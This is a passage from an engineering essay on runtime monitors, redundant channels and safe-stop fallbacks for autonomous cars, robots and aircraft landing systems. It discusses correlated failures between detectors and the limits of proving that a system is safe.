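They can also require two detectors to agree, as *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* does. If their errors are independent, two detectors like the one above would together catch about 90% of the conditions, with false alarms in 0.25% of minutes, and 1 alarm in 29 would be real.

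### Whether two channels miss the same things

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption for ordinary software in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simplified missile-defence problem. Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million random test cases. Six programs never failed, and even the worst failed in slightly less than 1% of cases.

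However, two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to about 126 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. The programmers were students working on a single problem, so the tenfold difference may not apply elsewhere, but the experiment shows that developing programs separately is not enough to make them fail independently.

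Shared mistakes are one explanation, and unequal difficulty is another. Suppose two pedestrian detectors each miss 1 person in 10,000 in easy scenes and 1 in 10 in hard scenes, and 1% of scenes are hard. Each misses about 1 person in 900 overall. An engineer who assumed independence would multiply the two rates and expect both to miss the same person about once in 830,000 encounters. But both miss with a probability of

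0.99 × (0.0001)² + 0.01 × (0.1)² ≈ 0.0001,

or once in 10,000. Within each type of scene, the detectors fail independently. They still fail together about 80 times as often as expected, because the same scenes are hard for both.

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) found that image-recognition networks with quite different designs made remarkably similar errors, but that these errors overlapped with people's little more than would be expected by chance. This favours a human driver as a second channel, as long as the driver is watching.

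The landing experiment gives a more encouraging result for monitors of different kinds. On uncorrupted images, the three monitors together caught 48% of the errors, close to the 50.6% expected if they had worked independently, so their detections overlapped very little. Under heavy noise, however, the monitor that uses the network's internal state caught only 6% of the errors, down from 20%, because the noise also disturbed the information it relied on. DINO also helped the object detector less on unfamiliar images. A second channel can therefore appear independent in ordinary conditions but lose that independence in the unusual conditions it is meant to cover.

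Different types of sensor are more likely to fail independently because they work on different physical principles. Low sun blinds a camera but not a radar. However, a parked van can hide a child from both a camera and a lidar, and the networks that interpret each sensor's data may have learned from the same labels, which omit the same people.

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) have little doubt that diverse channels improve reliability, but they consider it very hard to show by how much in a particular system. Volvo's braking system would probably have caught what Uber's software missed in Tempe. To include such protection in a calculation, engineers need to know what share of the first channel's misses the second one catches. They can measure this for glare or rain, but not for a condition that nobody has named. The savings in test data that BMW's engineers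 obtained from redundancy have the same limit.

### Bounding the consequence

Defenders of monitors have a good reply to much of this, which is that a monitor can limit harm without identifying what is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a nuclear plant's protection system needs only a few measurements, such as pressure, temperature and flow, to keep the reactor within a safe region. Operators don't have to foresee every reason why the pressure might rise. Ledinot (2021), in *CPS Engineering*, cites Leveson and likewise treats safety mainly as keeping a system under control despite disturbances.

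The equivalent for a car is to keep its speed low enough to stop within the stretch of road that its sensors positively show to be empty. With the brakes assumed above, it needs 19 clear metres at 50 km/h and 8.5 at 30 km/h. Like the solid-body rule, this guard does not need to recognise what is in the way. The car slows when its sensors cannot show that the road is clear, whereas with an ordinary object detector, the road counts as clear whenever nothing is detected. The guard also avoids much of the base-rate problem, because it does not try to distinguish the unmodelled minute from the other 9,999.

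Flood water and fresh concrete can still look like clear road, and a child can run into an area that was empty a moment ago. The reactor is also easier to monitor, because a few physical quantities describe most of the danger and engineers can measure all of them with sensors. For a car, no single instrument measures the distance to whatever it might hurt.

A guard is also simple enough to verify. Engineers can often prove that a small braking controller stays within its envelope, which they cannot do for a large neural network. For similar reasons, Joseph Sifakis and David Harel, in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* (2023), recommend combining learned and conventional components and relying more on assurance at run time. Zheng and colleagues describe the same idea as a separation of capability from authority, in which the learned part proposes actions and a checked part controls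 whether they happen. Their paper sets out an agenda and does not report a tested system.

Experience in aviation partly supports this reply. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern airliner has crashed because its software failed to meet its specification. They attribute all the failures to an earlier stage, when engineers check whether the safety requirements cover all the hazards. Careful industries can therefore build a guard that meets its specification, but they still have trouble specifying what it should do, and a mathematical proof cannot close the semantic gap in a term such as "empty road" or "safe distance".

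### When the car can stop safely

Most of these designs end with a safe controller taking over, and for a car that usually means stopping. Rueß and Burton list uncertainty about the safety envelope, and about a meaningful fallback to a human, among the problems of such systems. A safe stop exists only if several conditions hold:

- The alarm comes while the car is still in the recoverable set.
- The brakes, the steering and enough of the sensors still work.
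- The car can reach a place where it will not endanger anyone once it is stationary, including people in the vehicles behind.
- The place stays safe until help arrives.

The last condition can fail because of other cars, as it did when dozens of stalled Waymo taxis blocked junctions in San Francisco.

On a motorway with no hard shoulder, in a tunnel, on a railway crossing or in rising water, the car may have no safe place to stop. Designers can keep it off such roads, or define the recoverable set to require a reachable refuge, so that the car enters a long tunnel only if it could also get out in a degraded state. The backup must then be able to drive as well as brake. At 80 km/h, reaching an exit 5 km away takes nearly four minutes, and the backup must cope throughout with whatever made the main system fail. If an unknown condition affects both systems, the car must either stop in traffic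 or drive on with poor information.

Other machines have even fewer ways to stop safely. A surgical robot that freezes halfway through a cut may leave the patient bleeding, and a power grid cannot shut down without cutting off its users. The landing system of Dario and colleagues works from 3 nautical miles down to 0.08 nautical miles (about 150 metres) from the runway. Rejecting a doubtful image at 3 nautical miles gives the crew time to abandon the approach. At 150 metres, an airliner flying at 70 metres a second is about two seconds from the runway, so the same alarm leaves the crew almost no time to respond.
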